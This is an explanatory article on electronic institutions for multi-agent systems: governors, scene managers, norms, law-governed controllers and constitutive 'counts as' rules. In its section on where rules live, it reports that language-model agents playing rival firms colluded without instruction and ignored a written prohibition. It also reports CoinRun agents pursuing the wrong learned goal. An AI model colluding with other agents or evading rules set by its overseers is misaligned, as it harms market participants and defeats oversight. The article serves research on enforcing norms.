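# Electronic institutions for software agents: governors, constitutive rules and the enforcement of norms

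## What is an electronic institution, and why put agents inside one?

An electronic institution is a set of machine-readable rules for dealings between computer programs, together with the software that applies those rules as the programs interact. The rules specify which roles participants can take, what each role may do at each stage, and what obligations result. The participants are agents, which are programs of any internal design that choose their own actions in pursuit of goals. People can also take part. A group at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) near Barcelona developed the idea in the 1990s, starting from how a small Catalan port sells its fish.

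### Agents from strangers

Electronic institutions address a problem in open multi-agent systems, where nobody controls all the agents. Agents from different developers come and go, and the operator can neither inspect nor trust their inner workings. In *AMELI*, a 2004 paper on software for running electronic institutions, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues observed that researchers had until then assumed well-behaved agents and reliable infrastructure. Neither assumption holds in a system of self-interested agents, some of which may be fraudulent.

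Reading or rewriting the agents' code would help, but neither side has much reason to agree to it. Noriega (1997), in *Agent Mediated Auctions*, the doctoral thesis that introduced much of the approach, pointed out that a market operator does not want outside code interfering with its machinery. Traders do not want to give up their independence in tools, resources or knowledge. The operator can still control the messages the agents send each other and the effects those messages have.

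*Regulated MAS*, a chapter by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues on regulating multi-agent systems, lists the conditions that make an institution worth building. The agents may be malicious or incompetent, they have separate and possibly conflicting goals, and something is at stake in what they do. The activity also has to recur, since a one-off deal does not need standing rules.

### A fish auction and its vocabulary

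The standard example is the fish market at Blanes, on the Costa Brava, which Noriega describes in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*. The local boats unload their catch at an auction house, and staff label each box with its weight, variety and quality. An auctioneer starts from a fairly high price and rapidly calls lower ones until a buyer stops the count by saying "mine". The house collects the money, takes a commission and pays the fishermen. It checks beforehand that the buyer has enough credit, so a seller can accept a bid from someone they know nothing about.

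Now suppose the auction moves online and restaurants send software agents to bid for them. The IIIA group built such a system, called Fishmarket, and had to adapt the old conventions. Software reacts far faster than people, so the designers adjusted the auction clock. Two agents with the same buying strategy can also keep bidding at the same instant, round after round, which blocks the sale until the house adds a rule for breaking ties.

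Buyer, seller and auctioneer are roles. A role fixes what its holder may do, and because the rules attach to the role, they apply unchanged to an agent that has just arrived. The bidding round is a scene, a structured activity with its own roles and its own protocol, which is the permitted order of moves. Registering as a buyer and settling the bill are other scenes. Agents act inside a scene by sending illocutions, which are messages treated as acts, such as an offer, a request, an acceptance or "mine". The IIIA approach treats every interaction as an exchange of illocutions. Nothing else an agent does has any effect inside the institution, so it makes no difference to the institution whether the agent holds beliefs and intentions or is a very simple program.

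A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action. In the auction, the buyer who stopped the clock must pay for the box (an obligation), no buyer may bid beyond its credit (a prohibition), and any registered buyer may stay silent and let the price fall (a permission). Esteva and colleagues represented an obligation compactly as a record that a given agent must utter a given illocution in a given scene. The winning buyer's debt is then a record that this buyer must send a payment in the settlement scene, and the record remains until the payment arrives.

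None of these norms makes saying "mine" a purchase. The auction also needs a constitutive rule, which has the form "X counts as Y in context C". Here, saying "mine" while the auctioneer is calling prices for a box counts as accepting the box at the last price called. It is a brute fact that someone said a word, or that a server received a string of characters, because this holds whether or not any auction house exists. The purchase of a box of prawns is an institutional fact because it exists only under the house's rules.

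An act can break a norm and still be valid under a constitutive rule. The opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, gives the example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a mixed-faith couple unless they promise to raise their children in its religion. If he performs the ceremony without the promise, he has broken a norm and may face punishment, but the couple are still married because a separate, constitutive rule determines what counts as a marriage. Recent designs for language-model agents also use both kinds of rule. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) concerns a knowledge base that several agents share. It gives as a constitutive norm that a piece of text which passes review "counts as validated knowledge", while its regulative norms restrict which notifications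 the system may send.

### From traffic laws to AMELI

Some of the groundwork came from robotics. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" for artificial agents in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and developed them in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). They had in mind a building at Stanford with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. One programmer could not plan for all of them, and would have to start again whenever a robot joined or left. Letting the robots negotiate every encounter, or appeal each time to a central controller, could swamp the system. A convention fixed in advance avoids most of this. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate or appeal to a controller.

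Shoham and Tennenholtz proved results about such laws for robots on a square grid. Under their simplest law, all robots follow one fixed snaking route through every point of the grid. This prevents collisions, and each robot reaches its goal in a number of steps that grows, at worst, with the number of points on the grid. However, a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach a neighbouring point. A second law assumes that robots can detect close neighbours. It lays one-way lanes over the grid and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first. The robots then travel much more efficiently, still without collisions. Shoham and Tennenholtz also showed that the general problem of finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete, which places it in a class for which no efficient general method is known. As they acknowledge, all the guarantees depend on every programmer abiding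 by the law, which is a reasonable assumption in a university department but a doubtful one in a market full of strangers.

Noriega dropped the condition in his thesis. He wanted computational markets whose participants could be held to account, because buyers and businesses in the 1990s were wary of trading online without predictable ways to enforce contracts or assign liability. Auctions suited this purpose because they have few, simple moves, but developers can make the decision behind each bid as elaborate as they like. Very different agents could therefore compete under identical conditions.

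To make agents keep to the rules, Noriega introduced the governor, a component of the institution that attaches to one agent and filters the illocutions it sends and receives. Noriega's thesis compares the governor to a costume that equips the agent for its role. Carles Sierra, one of Noriega's two supervisors, suggested the name, thinking of the tutor who is responsible for a child's behaviour. Because the governor is outside the agent, the institution can accept agents of any architecture, and verifying the market requires checking only the governors. Noriega argued that such a check could show that bidding in the Fishmarket software was fair, since a governed agent could not stall, bid early or impersonate another buyer, however its developer had built it.

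The group next separated the general software from the fish market. By 2002 it had a framework called ISLANDER for specifying the rules of an institution. *Model Checking Electronic Institutions* (Huget, Esteva and colleagues, 2002) presents electronic institutions as a counterpart to the shared rules under which people deal with one another. In ISLANDER's graphical editor, designers draw the scenes, the protocol for each scene, and the paths that agents in a given role can take between scenes. AMELI, which followed in 2004, runs any institution specified in ISLANDER and mediates all communication between the agents. The same program could now run an auction house or a quite different kind of institution, with only the specification changed.

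Electronic institutions belong to the wider field of normative multi-agent systems, which studies any system in which norms affect the behaviour of agents, individually or together. Its researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, in 2007, 2009 and 2012, and the 2013 volume came out of the last seminar. Many of them study topics that an electronic institution does not require, such as how norms emerge and spread in a population with no designer. Even when someone designs the rules, giving each agent a governor is one of several possible arrangements. Noriega and colleagues mention another, social control by the other participants.

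### Three places where a rule can live

To stop a buying agent from bidding beyond its user's credit, the developer can build the prohibition into the agent, the user can write it into the agent's instructions, or the auction house can refuse to register the bid. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) draw the same distinction for systems built on language models in *Where Reliability Lives*. They write that when a system supposedly cannot take some invalid action, the reason may lie in learned model behaviour, in a prompt (the text given to the model), or in a boundary that the model cannot reach. People usually decide which it is by looking at an architecture diagram, and seldom by experiment.

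Social laws work from inside the agent. So do the habits a language model acquires in training, but its developers cannot simply read off what it has learned. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from the video game CoinRun. Agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to head for the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents ran past it, still avoiding every obstacle. An auction house has the further problem that it did not train the buyers' agents and cannot check how others trained them.

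A rule in the text is easy to write and change, but it relies on the agent to act on it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same group, tested such a rule by having language models play rival firms that repeatedly decide how much of several goods to produce. In this setting, such models tend to divide the market between them without being told to collude. Some firms played with no rule, some received a written prohibition on collusion, and others played under a published table of rules and penalties, which separate software enforced based on what happened in the market. The written prohibition brought no reliable improvement. Under the enforced rules, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition.

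That is good evidence that a bare instruction can fail when breaking it is profitable. It is weaker evidence that moving a rule out of the prompt helps by itself, because the enforced regime also added penalties, and its software never blocked or rewrote a firm's decision. The agents could still collude, but mostly found it less attractive. Whether an institution should prevent a forbidden act or penalise it afterwards is a separate choice, and designers of electronic institutions have used both methods.

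Electronic institutions put rules in the environment that receives an agent's acts. In the simulated settlement that Marsden and colleagues built, every attempted act goes to a ledger, which either accepts it into the official history or refuses it with a stated reason. The ledger checks the act against the state of the world, regardless of the agent's beliefs or identity. A credit check in an auction works the same way, so a careless agent, a dishonest one and one that never received the rule all get the same refusal. In the introductory lecture *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, De Vos (2025) calls institutions a "non-invasive" way to constrain software, since they don't require access to the agent's internals.

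An electronic institution can control only the acts that pass through it. In an example from Noriega and colleagues, a bank's software can make sure that an account is never overdrawn, but it cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. An online market also cannot make a seller ship the goods. The auction at Blanes depends on fishermen bringing their catch to the hall instead of selling it privately, and a contract holds them to that, which no auction software can replace.

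Designers of language-model agents returned to these ideas in 2025 and 2026 because their systems had recreated the old problem. Agents from many developers now trade and negotiate with one another, and the model inside each is what *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes as a black box. Pierucci and colleagues add that agents that behave well when tested alone can still drift into collusion once they interact, so they want safety guarantees to rest more on run-time institutions than on training. Researchers from the older field had been making the same point. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) warned against "reinventing the wheel", and *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) urged builders to adopt the roles, norms and organisational structures that multi-agent research had already worked out.

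## How does a governor decide whether an agent's action goes through?

In AMELI, the governor usually passes its agent's request to another part of the institution's software. That part compares the request with a specification, which a designer wrote in advance, and with a record of what has happened so far. The action goes through if the specification allows it at that point.

### The specification

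Designers draw the specification in ISLANDER. Each scene is a graph whose nodes are the conversation's possible states and whose arcs are the permitted moves between them. Each arc is labelled with either a timeout or an illocution scheme, which is a message template with blanks for the sender, the receiver and parts of the content. An agent moves the scene along an arc by sending a message that fits the template. If no valid message arrives in time, a timeout can move the scene on.

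*Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) formally models a falling-price fish auction with five states: start, bidding, price call, winner declaration and end. A timed pause leads from bidding to the price call, after which the scene either returns to bidding or ends without a winner. Bidding can also lead to the winner declaration and then to the end. No message can move the auction directly from the price call to the winner declaration, because the model has no such arc.

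A template sets the form of a message, and constraints on an arc can check whether its figures make sense. The software stores the values agents enter in templates, so constraints can compare new values with earlier ones. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2004), in *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions*, give the example of an English auction, where a constraint admits only bids above the last one. Esteva and colleagues use a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Once all the bids and offers are in, a constraint can restrict buyers to accepting the lowest offer.

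The scene's specification also lists, for each role, how many agents may hold it and the states at which they may enter or leave. A designer can easily get this wrong. d'Inverno and colleagues show a faulty version of the fish auction that gives buyers an exit but not the auctioneer, who can enter the scene but never leave. Their model prevents this by requiring that any role that can enter a scene can also reach a state where it may leave.

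A performative structure links the scenes into a network. The double-auction market has four scenes: an entrance, a meeting room, a trade room and an exit. In the meeting room, a trade manager collects requests to buy and sell. When enough traders want the same commodity, the trade manager opens a trade room for it, and each trader who goes in becomes a buyer or a seller. Any number of trade rooms can run at once, but there is only one meeting room.

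Agents move from scene to scene through transitions. At an "or" transition, an agent chooses where to go next. An "and" transition holds agents until all the required ones have arrived, then sends them into several scenes in parallel. The arc leading out of a transition determines whether an agent joins one running copy of the next scene, some of them, all of them, or a new copy.

ISLANDER checks the finished specification before anyone uses it. According to Arcos and colleagues, it looks for references to undefined elements, scenes that a role cannot reach and places where an agent would get stuck. It also checks that agents can fulfil their obligations. If a buyer must pay in the settlement scene, for example, there has to be a route to that scene. These checks catch many mistakes, but d'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that they do not cover every property in the formal model, and that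 no automatic method proves a design correct. The checks also apply only to the rules, so a buyer that can reach the settlement scene may still decide not to go.

ISLANDER then exports the specification as a file in XML, a standard text format, and AMELI loads it.

### The four internal agents

While an institution runs, AMELI keeps an execution state that records the agents present, the running scenes, the transitions with any agents waiting in them, and the pending obligations. For each running scene, it stores the current state of the conversation, the participants and their roles, and the values that earlier messages have filled in.

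AMELI is itself a multi-agent system, with four kinds of agent that belong to the institution. One institution manager starts the institution, admits agents and creates scenes. Each transition has a transition manager, which routes agents to the scenes they ask for. Each running scene has a scene manager, which applies that scene's protocol. Each outside agent has a governor.

Esteva and colleagues divide these components into a public layer, which contains only the governors, and a private layer, which contains the three kinds of manager. Once the institution has admitted an outside agent, that agent can communicate directly only with its governor, not with a scene manager or another trader. AMELI requires only that the agent open a communication channel and use the governor's message format.

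The governor accepts nine kinds of request:

| Purpose | Requests |
|---|---|
| Speaking | Say a message in a scene |
| Moving | Enter the institution; move from a scene to a transition; move from a transition to one or more scenes |
| Asking for information | Which scenes can I reach? Which transitions can I reach? What are my pending obligations? What state is this scene in? Who is in it? |

An agent can ask its governor about its position before it acts, which helps a newcomer whose developer knows little about the institution. Without being asked, the governor also passes on messages addressed to the agent and reports arrivals, departures, expired timeouts, and obligations that the agent has acquired or fulfilled.

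### One message accepted, another refused

Suppose a buyer in a trade room wants to accept the lowest offer, which is 20 euros a unit. The message takes this route:

1. The buyer asks its governor to say the acceptance in the scene. The request identifies the conversation, because the agent may be taking part in several scenes at once.
2. The governor replies "agree", "refuse" or "unknown". "Agree" means only that the request is a correct message, and the agent can still cancel it before processing begins.
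3. The governor forwards the acceptance to the scene manager.
4. The scene manager looks at the arcs leading out of the scene's current state. The acceptance is valid if it fits the template on one of them and satisfies that arc's constraints. Here, the scene manager has to compare the price with the offers already made.
5. The message is valid, so the scene manager moves the scene to its next state, stores the new values and sends the acceptance to the governors of the agents it is addressed to. They deliver it.
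6. The buyer's governor reports "success".

The seller receives the acceptance only after the scene manager has approved it, so the seller never has to check whether a message is allowed.

A screenshot of Esteva and colleagues' monitoring tool also shows a refusal. A buyer, BIGWire, tries to submit a demand for 0 units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejects it as invalid because it violates a constraint in the specification, and BIGWire's governor reports that the action has failed. Failure messages include a reason. The scene manager updates the scene and forwards messages only when they are valid, so the state of the auction doesn't change and the other traders don't receive the demand.

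BIGWire's error looks like a bug, which this kind of filter handles well. A faulty agent cannot corrupt the auction or confuse the other agents, and it is notified of what went wrong. But the filter does not stop a valid message that is unwise or misleading. If BIGWire had demanded a thousand units it had no use for, and no constraint had limited quantities, the demand would have gone through.

An agent also loses only time when its action is refused. In the 2004 design, BIGWire can try again. But if the current state has a timeout, only a valid message sent before it expires counts, so an agent that keeps sending invalid ones may miss its chance. The monitoring tool also displays refused attempts, and Arcos and colleagues suggest that operators use it to document fraudulent behaviour.

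Movements between scenes go through separate checks. When an agent asks to leave a scene, its governor looks in the performative structure for an arc that lets the agent's role reach the requested transition. If there is one, the governor tells the scene manager, which waits until the scene reaches a state where that role may leave. A buyer therefore cannot leave halfway through a bidding round unless the designer has made that state an exit. When the scene reaches an exit state, the scene manager checks that enough agents would remain in the role. At the transition, the transition manager checks where the agent has asked to go next. If the destination is a new copy of a scene, the institution manager creates it.

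### Accept an offer, then pay

The checks described so far only cover what may happen next in one scene. A debt, however, arises in one scene and the debtor settles it in another. In AMELI, the governor uses norms to handle debts and similar duties.

In the 2004 design, a norm has three parts: messages that activate it, messages that fulfil it, and the obligations that hold in between. It can also include conditions on the values in the messages. Written as a formula, the norm for a sale is:

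*done(market, accept) ∧ ¬done(payment, pay) → obliged(pay)*

If the buyer has accepted an offer in the market scene and has not paid in the payment scene, the buyer is obliged to pay. The governor splits this norm into two rules and runs them in a rule engine, a program that applies if-then rules to a changing list of facts. The facts are the messages that the governor's own agent has sent and received.

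A sale described by García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues in *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies* (2006) provides suitable figures. A seller offers a car for 1,200, and a buyer with 3,000 in credit accepts. Under AMELI's two-rule treatment, the buyer's governor starts with only the first rule:

- *Activation.* If a buyer accepts an offer from a seller at some price, add the obligation to pay that seller that price in the payment scene. Also add a fulfilment rule with the same names and price filled in.
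- *Fulfilment.* If this buyer pays this seller 1,200 in the payment scene, remove the obligation and delete this rule.

When the acceptance goes through, the activation rule fires. The governor records the debt, adds the fulfilment rule and informs the buyer of its new obligation. The governor has to fill in the names and the price when it adds the fulfilment rule, so that they are the same throughout the norm. Otherwise, a payment of 5 to somebody else might cancel the debt. When the buyer pays the right seller the right amount, the fulfilment rule removes the debt and then itself. The activation rule stays in place for the next purchase.

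If the buyer never pays, the fulfilment rule never fires and the obligation stays on the list. The 2004 paper describes no deadline that triggers a further step, and no fine, suspension or other penalty. Later papers sometimes describe AMELI as imposing sanctions, but the original design only filters messages, controls movements and tracks obligations.

The group sometimes claimed more for the design than the software can do by itself. Arcos and colleagues write that the institution guarantees that commitments are fulfilled. *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions* (2010), by Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu, one of whom belonged to the original group, reports that the platform cannot force an agent to act, move to another scene or terminate. If a scene needs an agent that is busy or has stalled, the process can stop altogether. The paper proposes adding a dispatcher, an institutional agent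 that invites suitable agents into the stalled scene, deals with those that decline, and creates new agents if necessary.

A designer can reduce the need to trust the buyer, though. In d'Inverno and colleagues' account of the fish auction, the auctioneer's declaration that a box is sold triggers the transfer of money from the buyer's bank account, so the buyer doesn't separately decide whether to pay. This works only when the institution has access to the account.

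García-Camino and colleagues address the problem by adding an explicit layer of norms. In their example, the buyer of the car becomes obliged to pay and prohibited from asking to leave the payment scene. The protocol may allow agents to leave at that point, but this buyer should not do so before paying. Their architecture also records each message first as an attempt and then, if it is legal, as an accepted utterance. Institutional rules can discard an illegal attempt, attach a sanction to it, or both. Sanctions depend on the record of attempts, because a system that kept only accepted messages would have no record of the illegal ones.

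The 2006 architecture also moves obligations out of the governors. In AMELI, each governor works from the messages of its own agent, which is enough to track a buyer's debt because the buyer sent the acceptance. But a rule such as "if any two traders collude, the auctioneer must stop the sale" depends on the traders' messages, and the auctioneer's governor may have seen neither. In the 2006 architecture, governors write messages to a shared store, and a separate institutional agent applies the rules to everything in it. Norms, including those that carry over from one activity to another, can then depend on what any number of agents do.

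### Which component checks the message?

In AMELI as first published, the governor checks that a request is well formed, tests whether the agent's role allows it to leave a scene by a given route, and manages obligations. The scene manager checks illocutions, although descriptions of electronic institutions often present the governor as checking everything its agent sends.

In the 2010 account by Ceballos and colleagues, each governor keeps its own copy of the institution's changing state, applies the conventions to everything its agent says, and passes on only valid messages. The 2004 governors were similar in that they already worked with the scene manager to maintain a shared view of the scene. But the 2010 governor makes the first decision itself, so BIGWire's own governor would have blocked its demand.

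If governors reject invalid messages, a badly written agent that sends thousands of them burdens mainly its own governor and not the scene manager that everyone shares. But the governors' copies of the scene then have to agree. If two buyers say "mine" at almost the same moment, each governor's copy may still show the box as unsold. Both governors would approve the bid, and some other component would have to decide which came first. A single scene manager handles one message at a time, so by the time it handles the second bid, the first has already changed the scene.

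Paes, Carvalho and colleagues (2007) raised this problem in *Enhancing the Environment with a Law-Governed Service for Monitoring and Enforcing Behavior*. As they read Esteva's architecture, every message from an agent leads the mediators to exchange further messages to keep their states consistent. Their system, M-Law, used one central mediator, which made it easy to enforce rules that depend on several agents and allowed all timing to use one clock. They acknowledged that the mediator could become a bottleneck in a very large system, and they were working on less centralised versions.

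Noriega argued in 1997 that checking the governors was enough to verify a market. In the 2004 design, an auditor would also need to check the scene managers, which decide on every bid, as well as the transition managers and the institution manager.

### Law-governed interaction

*Law-Governed Interaction* (2000), by Naftaly Minsky and Victoria Ungureanu at Rutgers University, also puts a mediator beside each agent, but lets it decide without consulting anyone. The paper calls the mediator a controller, and all the controllers in a group carry the same set of rules, the law. When an agent sends a message, its controller applies the law and may forward the message, change it or drop it. The recipient's controller applies the law again when the message arrives.

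Each controller stores a small record about its agent, called the control state, which the agent cannot alter. A decision may depend only on the event itself and this record, not directly on anything another controller has stored. This restriction allows the controllers to work independently.

Their main example is a database that many programs share. To keep any program from overloading it, the law gives each one a budget of queries. When a program sends a query, its controller checks that the budget is above zero, subtracts one and forwards the query. A program can also give part of its budget to another. Its controller subtracts the amount and sends a message to the recipient's controller, which adds the amount to the recipient's budget. Neither program can create budget for itself, and no central component has to keep track of the budgets.

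The law can also reclaim unused budgets. When a program receives some budget, its controller starts a ten-second obligation to use it. A query cancels the obligation and starts a new one. If ten seconds pass without a query, the controller returns the remaining budget to the regulator that issued it, which Minsky and Ungureanu call a sanction. The obligation has a deadline and a consequence that the controller carries out itself, neither of which the 2004 AMELI paper provides. The controller can carry out this consequence because the budget exists only in its own record, whereas it could not recover a car from a buyer who had failed to pay.

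An agent can ignore the law as long as it doesn't need the services that operate under it. But if the database accepts only messages sent under the law, anyone who wants to query it has to use a controller. The sending controller attaches a hash, a short code computed from the law's text, and the receiving controller compares it with the hash of its own copy to confirm that both are applying the same law.

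Minsky and Ungureanu estimated how much time this adds. They assumed that a message takes 100 milliseconds to cross a wide-area network, that a controller takes 1 millisecond to apply the law, and that an agent on the same machine as its controller can reach it in 0.1 milliseconds. Two applications of the law and two short hops add 2.2 milliseconds, or about 2%. A central coordinator elsewhere on the network adds about 100%, because every message has to cross the network twice. The coordinator also has to process all the group's messages, and at 2 milliseconds each it can handle only 500 a second, whereas the total capacity of separate controllers grows with the number of agents.

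These figures are calculated from typical values. The prototype at the time took 3.5 milliseconds to apply the law, but even at that speed the added time would be only about 7%. Security is a more serious problem, because an agent's owner could tamper with a controller on the owner's own machine. Strangers trading in a market would therefore want controllers on trusted machines elsewhere. By the same calculation, two remote controllers add about 200%, more than a central coordinator adds when it is not overloaded. If the agents share a trusted controller, the added time falls to about 100%. Local controllers therefore suit cases where the worry is faulty code rather than tampering. Esteva and colleagues give no timings for AMELI, so the speeds of the two systems can't be compared directly.

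The local approach suits the query budget, because a controller can check its own agent's remaining budget without information about the others. It suits an auction less well, because checking that a bid exceeds the last one requires information about another agent's bid. Minsky and Ungureanu show that their method can still enforce any rule that a central coordinator can, by having the law route every message through one designated agent that keeps the shared history. That agent is then a central coordinator for those rules. AMELI's scene managers are a compromise. Each one manages its own scene centrally, but a busy trade room does not have to delay the other scenes.

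### Rules in an organisation layer: MOISE and JaCaMo

AMELI and law-governed interaction both control messages. MOISE starts from the organisation, which includes the groups agents belong to, the goals they share and the duties of each role. In MOISE, agents can talk to each other directly, and the software intervenes when an action affects the organisation, such as taking on a role.

*A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations* (Boissier and Hübner, 2009) describes MOISE+, a version of the model in which a specification has three parts. The structural part defines roles and groups. The functional part breaks a shared goal into smaller goals and groups these into missions. The deontic part specifies which roles may or must take on which missions. For example, anyone who becomes a student in a laboratory must write a thesis.

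The rules operate through artifacts, shared software tools that agents can observe and use but that have no goals of their own. Each group has an artifact called a group board. When an agent asks to adopt a role, the group board checks that the role exists in that group, is compatible with the agent's existing roles, and still has a vacancy. If any check fails, the board rejects the request. So far this resembles AMELI's treatment of BIGWire, with the group board in place of the scene manager.

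For duties, another artifact, the normative board, records whether each norm is inactive, active, fulfilled or unfulfilled. When an agent has committed to a mission and one of its goals becomes possible, the agent is obliged to achieve that goal, but no software forces it to. If the agent fails to act in time, the board marks the norm as unfulfilled and shows this to the agents, who decide whether the failure is a violation and what to do about it. Boissier and Hübner leave this decision to agents because it takes judgement, whereas software can detect a missed deadline automatically.

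However, detection relies on the agent itself to change a goal's status to "achieved" on the board. The description includes no independent check that the student has really written the thesis. AMELI avoids this problem for payments inside the institution, where sending the payment message fulfils the obligation. It has the same problem with anything that happens outside the institution, which the governor cannot observe.

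Boissier and Hübner objected that middleware such as AMELI places the organisation in a separate layer that the participating agents cannot manage, which leaves them under its control. In their framework, agents can read the specification, observe the boards and decide whether to join. Some agents, which may include ordinary participants, can also create, replace and adapt the boards while the system runs. AMELI's agents can ask about their obligations and the state of a scene, but they cannot request a rule change. How much this matters depends on the participants. A research team may well want to reorganise itself halfway through a project, but an auction house would be unwise to let bidders adapt the auction.

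d'Inverno and colleagues make the opposite comparison. They note that the MOISE+ framework has no infrastructure that centrally mediates communication, and they argue that it can express only the equivalent of a single scene in their own model. The first point follows from the design, and it means that two agents can make a deal in direct messages without any board recording it. The second is a judgement by the developers of a competing approach, and it measures MOISE by its ability to describe conversations, which was not its main purpose.

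MOISE later became part of JaCaMo, a platform for building complete multi-agent systems. *Multi-agent oriented programming with JaCaMo* describes how the platform combines three existing tools: Jason for programming the agents, Moise for their organisation and CArtAgO for the shared environment, including the artifacts. The platform handles norms in a simpler language, which *A normative programming language for multi-agent organisations* introduced because software that interpreted the high-level organisational model directly was cumbersome to build. Designers can still write in terms of roles and missions, while the platform works with basic norms and obligations.

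## How does an action come to count as an institutional fact?

In AMELI, a message counts as a bid if it matches a template in the scene's protocol. Other designs state such conditions in explicit constitutive rules, which a designer can read and change separately from the norms.

### Searle's formula and why norms need it

The formula for constitutive rules, "X counts as Y in context C", comes from the philosopher John Searle. Smit and Buekens (2023) explain X as a natural object and Y as its institutional description. Researchers on software agents mostly apply the formula to actions. In an auction, for example, raising a hand counts as making a bid. Constitutive rules make an activity possible, as the rules of chess do. Searle contrasted them with rules such as table manners, which regulate eating, something people would do anyway.

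Norms usually refer to the Y side of the formula. In *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management*, De Brito, Hübner and Boissier (2019) give the example of a norm that the winner of an auction must pay its offer. The norm doesn't specify how an agent becomes the winner or which act counts as a payment. Software that registers only raised hands and transfers between accounts therefore cannot determine whether the winner has paid.

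A designer could instead write the norms directly about hands and transfers. Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, compare the two approaches for a society in which fencing a field makes it the fencer's property. One version of the law forbids entering fenced fields. The other has a constitutive rule that a fenced field counts as property, and a norm against trespassing on property. People violate both versions in the same situations, but the second needs an extra rule.

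The extra rule makes the law easier to maintain. If the society later recognises another way to acquire land, it adds one constitutive rule and leaves its property norms unchanged. In *Reasoning About Constitutive Norms in BDI Agents*, Criado, Argente and colleagues give a similar example. Looking at a book in an exam and looking at other players' cards both count as cheating, so a single norm can forbid both.

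Constitutive rules also make it easier to distinguish between laws that permit the same actions but classify things differently. Suppose people may walk through fenced fields beside a river. The law could treat the fields as property that anyone may enter, or as not property at all. People could walk there in either case, but a tax on property would apply only in the first.

De Brito and colleagues report that some researchers do the opposite and reduce norms to constitutive rules, expressing a norm as a rule that certain circumstances count as a violation. De Brito and colleagues themselves keep the two kinds of rule separate and use constitutive rules only to establish the facts that norms refer to.

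A status also needs consequences. The philosopher Frank Hindriks separates the conditions for applying an institutional term from what follows once it applies. Sileno, Boer and van Engers find his argument convincing in *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*. In the United States, notes issued by the Federal Reserve count as money, and a further rule gives money its use as a means of exchange. Counting a raised hand as a bid would make no practical difference if no rule or norm mentioned bids.

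### Why "counts as" is not an ordinary "if ... then"

An obvious way to program the formula is as a conditional: if Ana raises her hand, then Ana makes a bid. The standard conditional of logic is material implication. It is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, and true in every other case. If "counts as" meant the same thing, some strange conclusions would follow:

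| Property of material implication | Unwanted conclusion |
|---|---|
| It is true whenever the first part is false | If Ana keeps her hand down, then her raising it counts as buying the auction house |
| It is true whenever the second part is true | Once Ana has bid, a cough from the back row counts as her bid |
| The second part can always gain an "or" | Ana's raised hand counts as "Ana bids or the auctioneer resigns" |
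| Every statement implies itself | Ana's raised hand counts as Ana's raised hand |

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who brought the study of "counts as" into artificial intelligence in 1996, objected to the third of these inferences. In the passage that Sileno and colleagues quote, they describe someone performing a wedding by saying "I pronounce you man and wife". They thought it would be bizarre to conclude that these words also count as guaranteeing that the couple are married or Nixon is impeached.

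Jones and Sergot introduced a special connective, written *X ⇒ₛ Y*, which means that X counts as Y in institution *s*, so X guarantees that the institution creates Y. Applied to Ana, the rule guarantees a bid when she raises her hand, and the logic does not allow anyone to add the auctioneer's resignation. An ordinary conditional also holds, because the institution's constraints rule out Ana raising her hand without making a bid. But Jones and Sergot accepted that some conditionals that hold in an institution do not come from counts-as rules and instead express logical, causal or normative consequences.

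The connective was meant to capture institutional power, which is an agent's capacity to create or change institutional facts. In *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard define this power through roles. A priest has the power to marry a couple by making certain gestures if those gestures count as marrying them when made by someone in the role of priest. A guest who makes the same gestures does not marry the couple. In the auction, Ana can bid because she is a registered buyer and a rule makes a buyer's raised hand count as a bid.

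### Classification and belief rules

Jones and Sergot specified which inferences the counts-as connective allows, but said little about what kind of connection it represents. In *On the Logic of Constitutive Rules*, Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2007) start from the idea that counts-as statements classify things. They distinguish three meanings of these statements, ranging from classification within a context to a constitutive rule in the full sense.

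Sileno and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an example from Davide Grossi's doctoral thesis, in which a park bans vehicles. The park's regulations include the constitutive rule "Conveyances transporting people or goods count as vehicles". Bicycles are such conveyances regardless of the regulations. Together, these statements imply that bicycles count as vehicles in the park. This classification depends on the regulations, but nobody had to enact it separately.

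Ana's case divides in the same way. The auction house might have a constitutive rule that a visible signal from a buyer counts as a bid. A raised hand is a visible signal in any setting, so raising one counts as a bid in this house, as does raising a catalogue, although the rule mentions neither. Separating the rule from the fact that a raised hand is visible lets the designer see that the house could repeal only the rule.

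Boella and van der Torre describe the institution metaphorically as an agent, with regulative norms as its goals and constitutive rules as its rules for forming beliefs. By their definition, *p* counts as *q* in context *C* if the institution believes that *p* and *C* together have *q* as a consequence. For example, the belief that Ana has made a bid belongs only to the institution and has no counterpart in the physical world. They are not proposing that institutions have minds. The metaphor lets them handle both kinds of rule in one model, in which an agent can also predict how the institution will respond to the agent's actions.

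The paper expresses the belief rules in input/output logic, where each rule pairs conditions with a result. If *a* leads to *x* and *x* leads to *z*, the logic can derive that *a* leads to *z*. It does not derive that *a* leads to *a*. Boella and van der Torre had allowed this inference in earlier work but came to regard it as a mistake, because a raised hand is a brute fact and should not also appear among the institution's own categories. The paper's simplified version also blocks the Nixon problem, since the result of a rule must be a single fact or its negation and cannot contain an "or".

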